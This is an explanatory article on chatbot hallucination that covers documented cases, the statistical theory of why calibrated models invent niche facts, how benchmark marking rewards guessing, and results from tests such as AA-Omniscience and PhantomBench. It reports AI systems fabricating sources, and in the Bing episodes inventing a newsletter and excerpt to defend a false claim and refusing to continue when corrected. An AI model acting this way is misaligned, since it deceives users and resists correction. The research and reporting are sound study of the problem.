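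When Davis asked for the source, ChatGPT apologized and said it could not find the study. Asked how the mistake had happened, it answered that its training data ended in 2021 and that it had no access to newer research. Davis rightly rejected this explanation, because a lack of recent studies might cause a model to overlook a real paper but doesn't explain why it would invent one with a specific result.

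Davis argued that the apology turned a careless falsehood into a lie, because it amounted to an admission. Several readers disagreed in the comments. Teresa Kubacka wrote that a system with no notion of truth can't lie, and another pointed out that the apology was also generated text, modelled on authors who apologize when others dispute their work. The readers had the better argument. When one of them, Natan Slifkin, asked ChatGPT whether it had made up several nonexistent papers it had cited, it insisted that it only cited real ones. If the same question can get a confession or a denial, neither is good evidence that the chatbot has checked anything.

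Hayley Born, a doctor at Columbia University Irving Medical Center, was using Bard to prepare a presentation and asked it for references, according to Scimex's *AI chatbots 'hallucinate' a research paper that doesn't exist*. Bard cited "Telemedicine for the management of airway stenosis", on treating a narrowed windpipe remotely, as an article in *Expert Review of Respiratory Medicine*. The journal exists, but Born could find no trace of the article.

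Born then asked Bard to summarize the article, and it quickly did. After more fruitless searching, Born asked whether the paper existed. Bard apologized, said it had double-checked, and correctly replied that the paper, which it now attributed to "Thomas et al (2022)", did not exist. Bard had summarized the paper as if it were real in response to a request that assumed it existed, whereas Born's last question invited doubt.

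Finally, Born tried Microsoft's chatbot, which claimed to have found the article and gave an abstract. A system that will write an abstract for any plausible title can't confirm that a paper exists, though someone who had seen only the two chatbots' summaries might have taken the second as confirmation of the first.

### The Battlestar Galactica newsletter

Bard and ChatGPT backed down when Born and Davis questioned them. Shane found that Bing's chatbot, when it was new, stuck to its answers instead. She asked it about AI Weirdness, where she could check every claim herself.

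Bing began by naming real types of post from the blog, including one on paint colours invented by a language model. It gave two examples, "Dorkwood", which had appeared on the blog, and "Literally Grab", which hadn't. When Shane asked for more, Bing listed ten. The first six, including "Grass Bat" and "Stoner Blue", were genuine, and the last four were false. Because the genuine names were also nonsense produced by an AI, the false ones would have looked out of place only to Shane.

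Shane objected that one of the four, "Dull Lavender", had never been on the blog. Bing apologized but kept the colour, claiming that according to its search results a neural network had generated it using HSV, a way of encoding colours as numbers. It added two more names from the same supposed experiment. Shane had run an experiment with HSV, but it produced none of the three colours.

The longest chain began when Bing mentioned an AI Weirdness post about the television series *Battlestar Galactica* that did not exist. Shane told Bing this and asked whether it had made the post up or found it on a different blog. Bing ran a search and said it had done neither. It said the post came from Shane's newsletter, which it described as separate from the blog, and contained an episode summary written by GPT-3, an older language model. Shane's newsletter is just the blog sent out by email.

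This second invention explained away the evidence against the first, because a post in a separate newsletter wouldn't be on the blog. It also resembled one of the two possibilities in Shane's question, that the post had appeared elsewhere.

Shane then asked for a quotation from the summary. Bing produced several paragraphs in which the character Gaius Baltar wakes from a nightmare in a cell and Admiral Adama briefs two pilots on a rescue. It also gave a numbered reference with a real link, but the link led to Shane's post about Galactica, a Meta language model that often made up facts. The shared word "Galactica" probably explains the link and may explain how Bing came up with the *Battlestar* post.

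Bing responded to the first challenge by adding a newsletter and to the second by adding an excerpt with a citation, which left far more apparent evidence for the post than at the beginning. It also added false details when Shane went along with an invention. Bing summarized the Galactica post correctly in outline but added an example about a planet made of cheese. When Shane asked how she had got Galactica to produce facts about this planet, Bing invented both the question she had supposedly typed and Galactica's answer, that the planet was called Cheesia.

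Bing once attributed five persuasive techniques to another of Shane's posts. None of them appeared there, and when Shane told it so, it replied that it preferred not to continue the conversation.

Shane's explanation is that Bing's chatbot was only playing the role of a search engine, filling in its lines in an imaginary transcript. Many of the dialogues in its training text are arguments, and people whose facts are challenged in internet arguments usually produce more facts to defend the original claim, as Bing did. Willison describes another user's conversation from the same month in which Bing insisted that the year was 2022. When the user replied that their phone showed 2023, Bing suggested that the phone might have a virus.

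This explanation fits both Bing's response and the apologies to Davis and Born, since people on the internet also apologize, so it can't predict which response a challenge will get. Post-training may account for the difference. Willison guessed that Microsoft had relied mainly on written instructions to control Bing, whereas OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on responses that people preferred. Several users had got Bing to reveal what seemed to be those instructions, which required Bing to use only facts from its search results when the results were incomplete, and never to write a link that the results did not contain. In Shane's excerpt, the link came from a real page, but the facts did not.

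### Later versions

Microsoft's chatbot is now called Copilot, and Google's Bard is now Gemini. The evidence on how their successors, or ChatGPT's current models, handle similar prompts is indirect, because none of it comes from repeating the 2023 tests with the same prompts on the models of late 2026. OpenAI's 2025 figures on abstention suggest that a request like Davis's would now produce fewer invented studies. A chatbot with web search can also look for a paper before describing it, although Bing already had web search in 2023. In the Jurilovca case, ChatGPT still confirmed an event that was not happening in September 2026, even to the village's mayor.

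In every case in the table, the decisive check came from outside the chatbot.

| Case | What the user supplied | What was real | What was invented or wrong | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's nightlife list, 2023 | A request for nightlife in Mexico City | Apparently all five venues | A website, missing reviews, probably one whole description | Brereton's search of review sites |
| Weldborough, 2025 | Unknown; the article promised seven experiences | The village and other springs | The hot springs | Visitors asking at the hotel |
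| Jurilovca, 2026 | A question about the festival | The village and past festivals | The 2026 festival | The town hall's announcement; the visitors' arrival |
| Chocolate cake, 2023 | A photograph, which the model may not have received | The cake | The dish identified | The writer had baked the cake |
| Air-fryer recipes, date uncertain | A topic, then requests for sources and links | The websites and one link | Five page addresses | Site searches and the Wayback Machine |
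| AAAS study, 2023 | A question about tweets and citations | The association and the research topic | The study and its 9% result | Davis's search and an editor at *Science* |
| Airway-stenosis paper | A request for references, then for a summary | The journal | The paper, its summary and an abstract | Born's searches |
| *Battlestar Galactica* post, 2023 | Questions about AI Weirdness, then challenges | The blog and the linked page | The post, a separate newsletter and an excerpt | Shane's knowledge of her own blog |

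## Why training leaves niche facts unknown and rewards guessing

In January 2023 the same chatbot gave Davis an accurate answer about vaccines and autism but invented a study about tweets and citations. Kalai and colleagues explain this sort of unevenness with a two-part argument. First, they prove that a model that fits the statistics of its pretraining text well will make errors on facts that have no pattern and that the text rarely mentions, even if every sentence in the text is true. Second, they observe that a guess has a better expected score than "I don't know" on most of the tests on which developers compete, so developers who tune a model to do well on those tests also tune it to guess.

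### Facts without a pattern

A model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can work out that 572 is less than 120,523 without having read it anywhere. But no such rule gives the publication date of Stephen King's novel *The Shining*, so a model can learn that it came out in 1977 only through repetition, as *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out.

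Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call facts like this arbitrary. Their example is a sentence about Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A model that predicts text well should give such sentences a reasonable probability, since people often write them. But a sentence the model makes up, with its own name, restaurant and day, will almost certainly be false. A model that predicts well will therefore invent such facts even when its training data is perfect.

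How many inventions to expect depends on how much the training text leaves out. Statisticians can estimate this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing and that I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 statements that each give a festival's start date, and 200 of them are about festivals that no other statement mentions. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that its festival appears nowhere in the other 999. Someone who has read 999 such statements should therefore expect about a 20% chance that the next one is about a festival new to them.

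The 20% is a share of statements, not of festivals. If the other 800 statements cover 200 festivals with four mentions each, half of the 400 festivals appear only once, but the rate is still 20%. The rate applies when people ask about festivals in the same proportions as the statements mention them, which means mostly famous ones. Someone who asks only about village fairs will far more often ask about one the chatbot doesn't know.

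### Why producing true statements is as hard as recognizing them

To turn missing facts into errors, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with checking. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones drawn from the training distribution and half drawn evenly from all the plausible false ones. The task is to sort them. Any language model can do this after a fashion. Let |E| be the number of possible false statements, and label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If err is the probability that the model's own output is false, and err_iiv is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "Is It Valid"), then

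err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at the cut-off. Statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E| make up some share of its output and some share of real text, and δ is the gap between those two shares.

The inequality follows from the two ways of sorting a statement wrongly. One is placing a false statement above the cut-off. Each of these has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so if a tenth of all false statements are above the cut-off, they make up more than a tenth of the model's output. The other is placing a true statement below the cut-off. If 30% of real text is below it, a calibrated model also puts 30% of its output there. Each true statement below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of all output, and the rest of the 30% must be false.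 Adding the two amounts of false output gives the bound. It includes a 2 because true and false statements each make up half of the pile.

If a festival is missing from the training text, a model cannot tell its true date from a false one. It then sorts true dates from false ones little better than chance, so its sorting error rate, err_iiv, is close to one half, and the lower bound on err, the rate at which it generates errors, is close to 1. When the model answers questions, the same result holds if |V|/|E| is replaced by the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

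### The bound for facts seen once

The theorem about niche facts makes several assumptions. Each question c has a fixed set of possible answers, and chance picks one of them as correct, with equal probability and independently of every other question. The training text contains no errors. For each question it gives the correct answer with some fixed probability and "I don't know" otherwise, and there is only one way to write each answer. A singleton is a question that appears with an answer exactly once among the N training examples, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. Then for any training method, with a probability of at least 99%,

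err ≥ sr − 2/min_c|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c.

In the festival example, sr is 0.2 and each question has 364 wrong answers, so the first correction is about 0.005. With N = 1,000, however, the second correction is about 2.4. The right-hand side is far below zero, and since no error rate can be negative anyway, the bound gives no information. With the same share of singletons, it rises above zero only at around 330,000 statements. At 10 million statements, 2 million of them singletons, the second correction shrinks to 0.04, and the model must err on at least 15% of questions, minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some efficient training method gives a perfectly calibrated model with an error rate of at most

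sr − sr/(max_c|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

which is 20.4% in the larger example. The singleton rate is therefore close to the lowest error rate that a calibrated model can reach.

In their own simpler illustration, they expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% of those facts appear once. This rule is for very large samples. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, likewise treat the corrections in the earlier version of the bound as negligible at realistic data sizes. This is reasonable for a corpus drawn from the whole web, but for a narrow class of facts taken alone, such as the dates of eel fairs, only the informal argument about the next unseen festival still applies.

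That earlier version, from Kalai and Vempala, had no questions and no option to abstain. It has a similar form:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300·|facts|/|possible hallucinations| − 7/√n

Both versions require wrong answers to vastly outnumber right ones, as they do for dates and even more so for book titles. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so |E_c| is 1, the first correction in the newer theorem is 2, and the bound is again uninformative. *Innovation* (2026) separates two results in the earlier work: a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate, and it does so at roughly the rate at which unseen facts appear. It also shows that under weaker assumptions the bound becomes uninformative once the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

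### Calibration, and models that decline to answer

The argument depends on δ being small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps it small. Suppose the statements above the cut-off make up 70% of real text but only 60% of the model's output. Scaling up all their probabilities by a common factor, and scaling down the rest, would reduce the cross-entropy loss that training minimizes, so training pushes the model toward that change. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account, since the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala caution that this is a different kind of calibration from the one in their theorem, which concerns free text.

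A model that abstains can avoid the minimum error rate set by the bound if it is miscalibrated. For example, a model could make no errors by giving the right date for every festival in its training text and answering "I don't know" for all the others. But if the training text always gives a date, about 20% of the model's output is a response that never appears in that text. δ is then about 0.2, which cancels the singleton rate in the bound.

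Miao and Kearns tried a milder version of this. They deliberately miscalibrated a model to concentrate its probability on facts it had learned well, and it hallucinated less.

Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a program that answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. But nobody would want such a program as a chatbot. They also cite theoretical work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, which found that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. The practical question is therefore how much useful output a model must give up to avoid a given number of errors.

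### Inventions that the theorem doesn't explain

The theorem does not predict the false sources that ChatGPT and Bard gave Street, Davis and Born. According to Kalai and Vempala, statistics alone do not force a model to hallucinate references. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on university pages and in several indexes, so few papers are singletons. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as another possible cause, because a model's weights have to hold many kinds of information besides titles.

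The singleton rate sets a lower bound on a calibrated model's errors, but a model may not retain even a fact that appears two or three times. The title of Kalai's dissertation, for example, has probably been on several web pages for two decades, yet three chatbots got it wrong in 2025.

The 2025 paper treats weak models as a separate cause of error. In a sentence that began "She lost it", a 1980s program that predicted each word from the previous two could not use "She" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "out of". On pairs of such sentences, one with "She" and one with "He", it had to be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trained on. Modern models have far fewer such limits, but they still have some. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter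 and got it right. Spelling out the steps helps with counting letters, but it can't supply a date that the model never learned.

The theorem fits invented trends less neatly than birthdays. It assumes that every question has exactly one right answer besides "I don't know", as a birthday question does, along with 364 wrong ones. A question about the "linoleum harvest" meme has no right answer. Kalai and Vempala mention a similar prompt, which asks for the names of the 15 Elves of San Salami, but leave it outside their model. The general inequality could still apply if "there is no such meme" counted as the valid response. But someone would have to sort every plausible reply into valid or false, and readers couldn't agree on how to classify the badger answer. The framework also counts a long reply with one false detail as the same single error as a reply that is false throughout. For trends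 and memes, the theory is therefore closer to an analogy, and experiments with made-up concepts are better evidence.

### How tests reward a guess

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain wherever pretraining left a gap, but it often doesn't, which Kalai and colleagues blame on how tests are usually marked. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing a festival's date correctly. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, guessing has an expected score of 0.1 and "I don't know" scores 0. Under this marking, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

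Now take away three points for a wrong answer. The expected score of the 10% guess becomes 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6, and abstaining is much better. In general, if p is the chance of being right and k the penalty, a guess is worth p − (1 − p)k, which is positive only when p is above k/(1 + k). With k = 3 that means 75%. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, an examiner sets the penalty at t/(1 − t). (The paper's text lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

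| Answer only above | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score, 10% chance of being right | 60% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary marking) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.6 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −8.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests, including GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade each reply on a scale from 1 to 10, but its grading guide suggests that an admission of ignorance may score below a "fair" reply that contains hallucinations.

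"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that the instructions for each question state the confidence threshold for answering and the penalty for a wrong answer, as some human exams do. India's JEE entrance exam, for example, penalizes wrong answers. If the penalty is hidden, no single model is best overall, because cautious and bold models suit different penalties. Stating the threshold lets one model adjust to it, and testers can check whether the model's error rate falls as the threshold rises. The paper also argues for adding these rules to established tests, because a few extra hallucination tests are unlikely to make much difference while the main leaderboards still reward guesses.

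The arithmetic is sound, but it's less clear how much of a chatbot's behaviour it explains. Four of the ten tests measure mathematics, programming or following instructions, and three others, such as GPQA, consist of academic questions. The explanation works only if a habit of always attempting an answer carries over from coding problems to questions about a village fair. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. A leaderboard score also isn't a training reward. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about marking and adds a more direct way that training can encourage guessing. In post-training, the people who rate responses often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, and developers base the reward on these ratings, so it reflects that preference. Language models that act as judges tend to favour longer answers and can mark fluent inventions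 as correct. If this feedback matters more than test marking, changing how public tests are marked would leave much of the incentive to guess in place.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) objects that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and a reward for not abstaining, without separating them by experiment. To separate them, the preregistered study compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model can retrieve almost nothing in either case, but the honest reply differs. The study also examines how fabrication changes during post-training and when the prompt changes. Its stated aim is to complement the statistical argument, not to correct it.

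### What abstaining costs

Telling a model to answer only if it knows may not stop it from guessing. DeepSeek-V3 had that instruction when it gave three wrong birthdays for Kalai. Training a model on more facts may not solve the problem either. Kalai and colleagues cite Gekhman and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning a model on new information could reduce hallucinations at first and increase them later.

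The SimpleQA results given earlier for two OpenAI models suggest that training a model to abstain can make a large difference. With no penalty for wrong answers, o4-mini beats the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini by 24 to 22. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the scores are −51 and −4, and with a three-point penalty they are −201 and −56. This isn't a controlled experiment, because the models differ in more than their readiness to abstain. Still, the comparison suggests that most of the extra abstentions replaced wrong guesses. It also shows that a developer could cut wrong answers sharply while the major tests were still rewarding guesses.

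A model that already abstains often seems to lose more correct answers for each error it avoids by abstaining further. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model abstains less than Mythos 5 on factual questions without web access. It gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score is slightly lower. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, and the change came only from answering more questions, the extra answers were right slightly less than half the time. By declining those questions, Mythos 5 would have withheld nearly one correct answer for every wrong one it avoided. A user who wants a quick lead to check might prefer the newer model, but someone who will print the answer in a newspaper supplement should prefer the older one.

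### Wrong answers and abstentions in autumn 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced an independent test that is scored in roughly the way Kalai and colleagues recommend, although they thought separate tests of this kind would not suffice. The test consists of factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer does not lower it. This amounts to a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%.

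When the test began, the best models scored only slightly above 0, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs it. Claude 4.1 Opus led because of its low hallucination rate, while the OpenAI and xAI models near the top owed their scores more to knowing the answers. A year later the leader scores far higher, even though the company removed the easiest questions in October 2026. On the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting has 79% correct answers and a net score of 67, which implies about 12% wrong answers and leaves about 9% for partial answers and abstentions. When GPT-6.2 Astra was released in November, only Fable 5.2 had more correct answers, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

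The published "hallucination rate" for this test is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not among all questions. For Fable 5.2, which has the best net score, that is about 12 out of 21, or 57%. It gets only about one question in eight wrong, but when it doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than not.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at a medium effort setting, has a rate of 4%, the lowest on the board, so its wrong answers can't exceed about 4% of all questions. Its net score can't exceed 64, the third-highest result, so it answered at most about 65% correctly and left roughly a third or more without a full answer. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is just behind the Gemini models with a rate of 8%. A low rate is therefore not a sign of broad knowledge. In OpenAI's summary of their paper, Kalai and colleagues list the belief that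 only large models can avoid hallucinations as a common misconception.

Another test, ECLeKTic, comes closer to niche facts because it draws its questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when its designers collected them. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that across 12 languages the model gave wrong answers to 12.1% of these questions and responded to 55.2% that it was unsure. The same model got 70.2% right on SimpleQA Verified, a variant of SimpleQA.

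| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Partial answer or abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 2025 figures | SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, 2025 | SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | ECLeKTic | about 33% | 12.1% | 55.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, autumn 2026 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 79% | about 12% | about 9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, autumn 2026 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | at most about 65% | about 4% or less | about a third or more |

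The three tests differ in difficulty, so only rows from the same test are comparable. Even within a test, which model scores higher depends on the penalty for errors. If each error lost three points instead of one, Fable 5.2's score would drop from 67 to about 43, and Gemini 4 Carbon would overtake it if Gemini answered at least half of the questions correctly. Fable 5.2 might also abstain more if the instructions stated the higher penalty.

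## How a question that assumes a thing exists draws out an invention

Stating a penalty for errors can make a model guess less, and so can rewording the question, which any user can do. For example, "When did Little Tarrow crown its first Eel King?" could become "Does Little Tarrow crown an Eel King?" The village has never had an Eel King, and an honest reply to either question would say so, but the first assumes there was one and calls for a date, while the second can be answered with a yes or no.

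People seldom ask what year something began unless it did begin, so a date usually follows such a question in training text. A model that has learned this pattern will put much of its probability on replies that supply a date. If someone asks whether the thing exists, "no" is an ordinary reply. That question also takes less knowledge to answer, since a model may have enough information to doubt a name without knowing anything else about it.

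An assumption can also hide the fact that information is missing. In an example from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), an arithmetic problem gave no prices. When the question mentioned that Jones was born in Ohio and asked for a total in dollars, the model replied that the total couldn't be determined. When the question instead mentioned that Jones sold the items for $3 each, a price the researchers had made up, the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42. That answer is arguably defensible, since the question began with "given that" and so invited the model to accept the figure. In similar tests based on a written passage, however, models sometimes wrote that the passage itself stated the invented fact.

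Models did far better in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), which asked them about facts missing from a text they were given. They invented no answers in 5,760 responses. The models could check the question against the text, and the question didn't supply the missing fact. Someone who asks a chatbot for the date of the first Eel King gives it no text to check and implies that there was one.

### How PhantomBench makes things that don't exist

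In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) compared these kinds of question on a large scale. They needed names that sounded real but referred to nothing, so they cut up real names and recombined the parts. To make the technical term "entermolecule chemistry", they joined the start of "enteric" to the end of "macromolecule" and replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" with the result. To name what they call an entity, such as a festival, conference or accident, they combined a common pattern like "Methods in" with a rarer phrase like "Intelligent Human".

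Some recombined names are real, so Jung and Gonen searched for all 109,573 candidates in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, and removed the 31,001 that appeared at least once. After thinning out entities that shared the same pattern, they had 62,411 names (36,901 terms and 25,510 entities). A thing can exist without appearing in Dolma, particularly if it is newer than 2023, when the collection ends, so they had a model with Google Search look up 2,260 of the names. It flagged 104 as existing, and removing those made almost no difference to the results.

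The questions came in four basic types. One asked whether the thing existed ("Is there anything called X?"), and the other three assumed that it did and asked what it meant, when it began or happened, or where. For some terms, Jung and Gonen also asked about the origin of the word, its applications and related concepts. They tested 23 models, six on the full set and the rest on smaller subsets.

Because the named things didn't exist, any reply that treated a name as real counted as a hallucination. A reply counted as an abstention if it expressed doubt, asked for context, suggested a typing error, or broke the name into parts and offered a guess at its meaning. An explanation of the badger saying would therefore count as an abstention if the chatbot had presented it as a guess. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the replies, and on a sample of 120 it agreed with human annotators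 at least as well as they agreed with one another.

### Existence, meaning, date and place

The six models that took the full test treated the invented thing as real in 16.2% of replies when asked whether it existed and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. These were small models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and they varied widely, with Gemma 3 12B hallucinating in 73.3% of its replies overall and Llama 3.1 8B in 7.3%. But the gap also appears in Google's much newer Gemini 3.6 Flash, which accepted 6.3% of invented terms when asked whether they existed and 41.6% when asked what they meant.

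The table gives the share of replies about invented terms, in per cent, that treated the term as real.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.9 | 50.9 | 5.9 | 21.5 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.8 | 13.7 | 6.9 | 14.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
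| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.4 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 14.1 | 27.1 |

The assumption of existence can't be the whole explanation. "When did entermolecule chemistry originate?" assumes the field exists, just as "What does entermolecule chemistry mean?" does, yet Llama 3.1 8B invented an answer to under 1% of date questions, compared with 14.3% of questions that asked directly about existence. Jung and Gonen suggest that the range of acceptable answers also matters. A date question has a narrow range, whereas many different definitions would sound right. A model can also build a definition from the parts of a name like "entermolecule chemistry", but those parts give no hint of a year.

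Comparing questions about existence with questions about meaning therefore changes both the assumption and the kind of answer wanted. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) comes closer to isolating the assumption, because it sorts questions about factual claims by how strongly their wording takes the claim for granted. With medium reasoning effort, the accuracy of GPT-OSS 20B fell from 70.6% at the weakest of five levels of assumption to 54.5% at the strongest. The study tested claims that might be true or false rather than names that might refer to nothing, but the result supports the view that an assumption lowers accuracy on its own.

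Models also invented more about made-up names that looked more plausible, such as those closest to the real names they came from. The correlation was only about 0.2, but it was in the same direction in all seven models Jung and Gonen checked for it. People who make up a name as a joke may therefore see fewer fabrications than people who half-remember a real one.

### Size, reasoning and specialist training

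Larger models did not always hallucinate less. When Qwen 3 models were asked about the meaning of invented entities, the hallucination rate fell from 31.0% of replies for the 1.7-billion-parameter version to 9.9% for the 14-billion version, then rose to 23.5% for the 32-billion version. Llama's larger model was also worse than its smaller one on most types of question, although the two come from different releases (3.3 and 3.1), so size isn't the only difference.

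The results for models that write out their reasoning are harder to interpret. Jung and Gonen found that these models hallucinated more than the others on questions that assumed existence. Yet GPT-OSS 20B did better with more reasoning, and its hallucination rate on questions about the place of a term fell from 72.7% at low effort to 43.9% at medium effort. Part of that improvement may not be real, because the rate covers only finished answers, and at medium effort the model finished only about a quarter of those questions before hitting its length limit.

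*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), by contrast, found that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were better than non-reasoning models at challenging false presuppositions. Different models differ in more than reasoning, so it is more informative to compare one model with reasoning on and off. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, stronger assumptions cut the accuracy of Qwen 3 8B from 68.0% to 61.6% with reasoning off, but only from 68.2% to 67.3% with it on. GPT-OSS 20B lost about 15 points either way. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, found that reasoning made GPT-5.2 abstain more on short factual questions, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less. Whether reasoning helps seems to depend on how developers trained the model.

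Training a model in a specialist field didn't reliably reduce its hallucinations about invented terms from that field. MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Gemma, hallucinated on 47.2% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90.1% for the general version. But two specialist versions of Mistral hallucinated more often than the original: the medical model BioMistral (76.0% against 66.8%) and the legal model SaulLM (89.7% against 63.8%).

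The models that abstained most on invented names, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, also tended to abstain more on common real names, so some of their success probably came from general caution rather than good judgment. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes a small model, built to run on a user's own device, that showed the opposite pattern. It invented answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises and refused only 0.7% of 150 questions it should have answered.

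### Inventions in answers that abstained

A reply that the judge counts as an abstention can still contain an invention. Jung and Gonen read 64 such replies and found that 23 went on to make specific claims about something related. They checked these claims on the web and found that 11 of the 23 replies contained something false. About one in six of the 64 replies therefore included a hallucination that the main figures leave out.

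One of their invented entities was the "Delta Air train crash". Mistral 7B first wrote that this was not a widely known accident, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport on 1 November 2017. Qwen 3 8B wrote that there was no well-documented event of that name, but described a Delta plane grounded by a derailment near Atlanta. A reader who sees a chatbot correct one mistake may well be more likely to trust the account it gives instead.

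### Are obscure things like nonexistent ones?

Tests with invented names are useful for niche topics only if models treat obscure real things similarly. Jung and Gonen argue that they do. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of name, abstention rates for invented names had a correlation of 0.78 with those for rare names and 0.31 with those for common names. Models also abstained in similar ways for invented and rare names, for example by expressing uncertainty rather than suggesting a typing error.

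HalluHard mainly tests long conversations, but it includes a smaller experiment that seems to contradict this. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions about art, research, geography, history and science. In art and research, they used the same question templates for fabricated items and niche ones, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models abstained more on the fabricated items and hallucinated more on the niche ones.

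Fan and colleagues argue that a fabricated title usually leaves no consistent trace in the training data, while a niche title leaves a faint one. That faint trace gives the model some chance of guessing correctly, and training has rewarded guesses. If they are right, someone who asks about a real but little-known painting is more likely to get an invented answer than someone who asks about an imaginary one.

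The two findings can both be true, because a correlation doesn't measure whether two rates are equal. Suppose that in three settings a model abstains on 90%, 70% and 50% of invented names, and on 60%, 40% and 20% of rare names. The correlation is 1, although the model abstains 30 percentage points less on rare names every time. PhantomBench shows that whatever makes a model abstain more on invented names tends to make it abstain more on rare ones too, even if the two rates differ.

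The experiments also differ in almost every part of their design:

| | PhantomBench comparison | HalluHard short questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented items | Recombined parts of real names, absent from Dolma | Made-up artworks and paper titles |
| Obscure items | Names with at most 15 matches in Dolma | Local-gallery artworks; papers with under 50 citations |
| Questions | One type asks about existence; three types assume it | All assume existence and ask for details such as authors, year or journal |
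| Models | Seven small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Newer models, including GPT-5.2 |
| Measure | Abstention | Hallucination and abstention |

Two of these differences could account for much of the disagreement. A paper with 40 citations may appear on far more than 15 web pages, so Fan and colleagues' niche items were probably more familiar to the models than Jung and Gonen's rare ones. Fan and colleagues' questions also ask for details, such as a DOI (a paper's permanent identifier), that a model could easily lack even when it recognizes the title, and their explanation predicts a guess in that situation. The models may matter too, if larger and newer ones are better at distinguishing a barely familiar name from an unfamiliar one.

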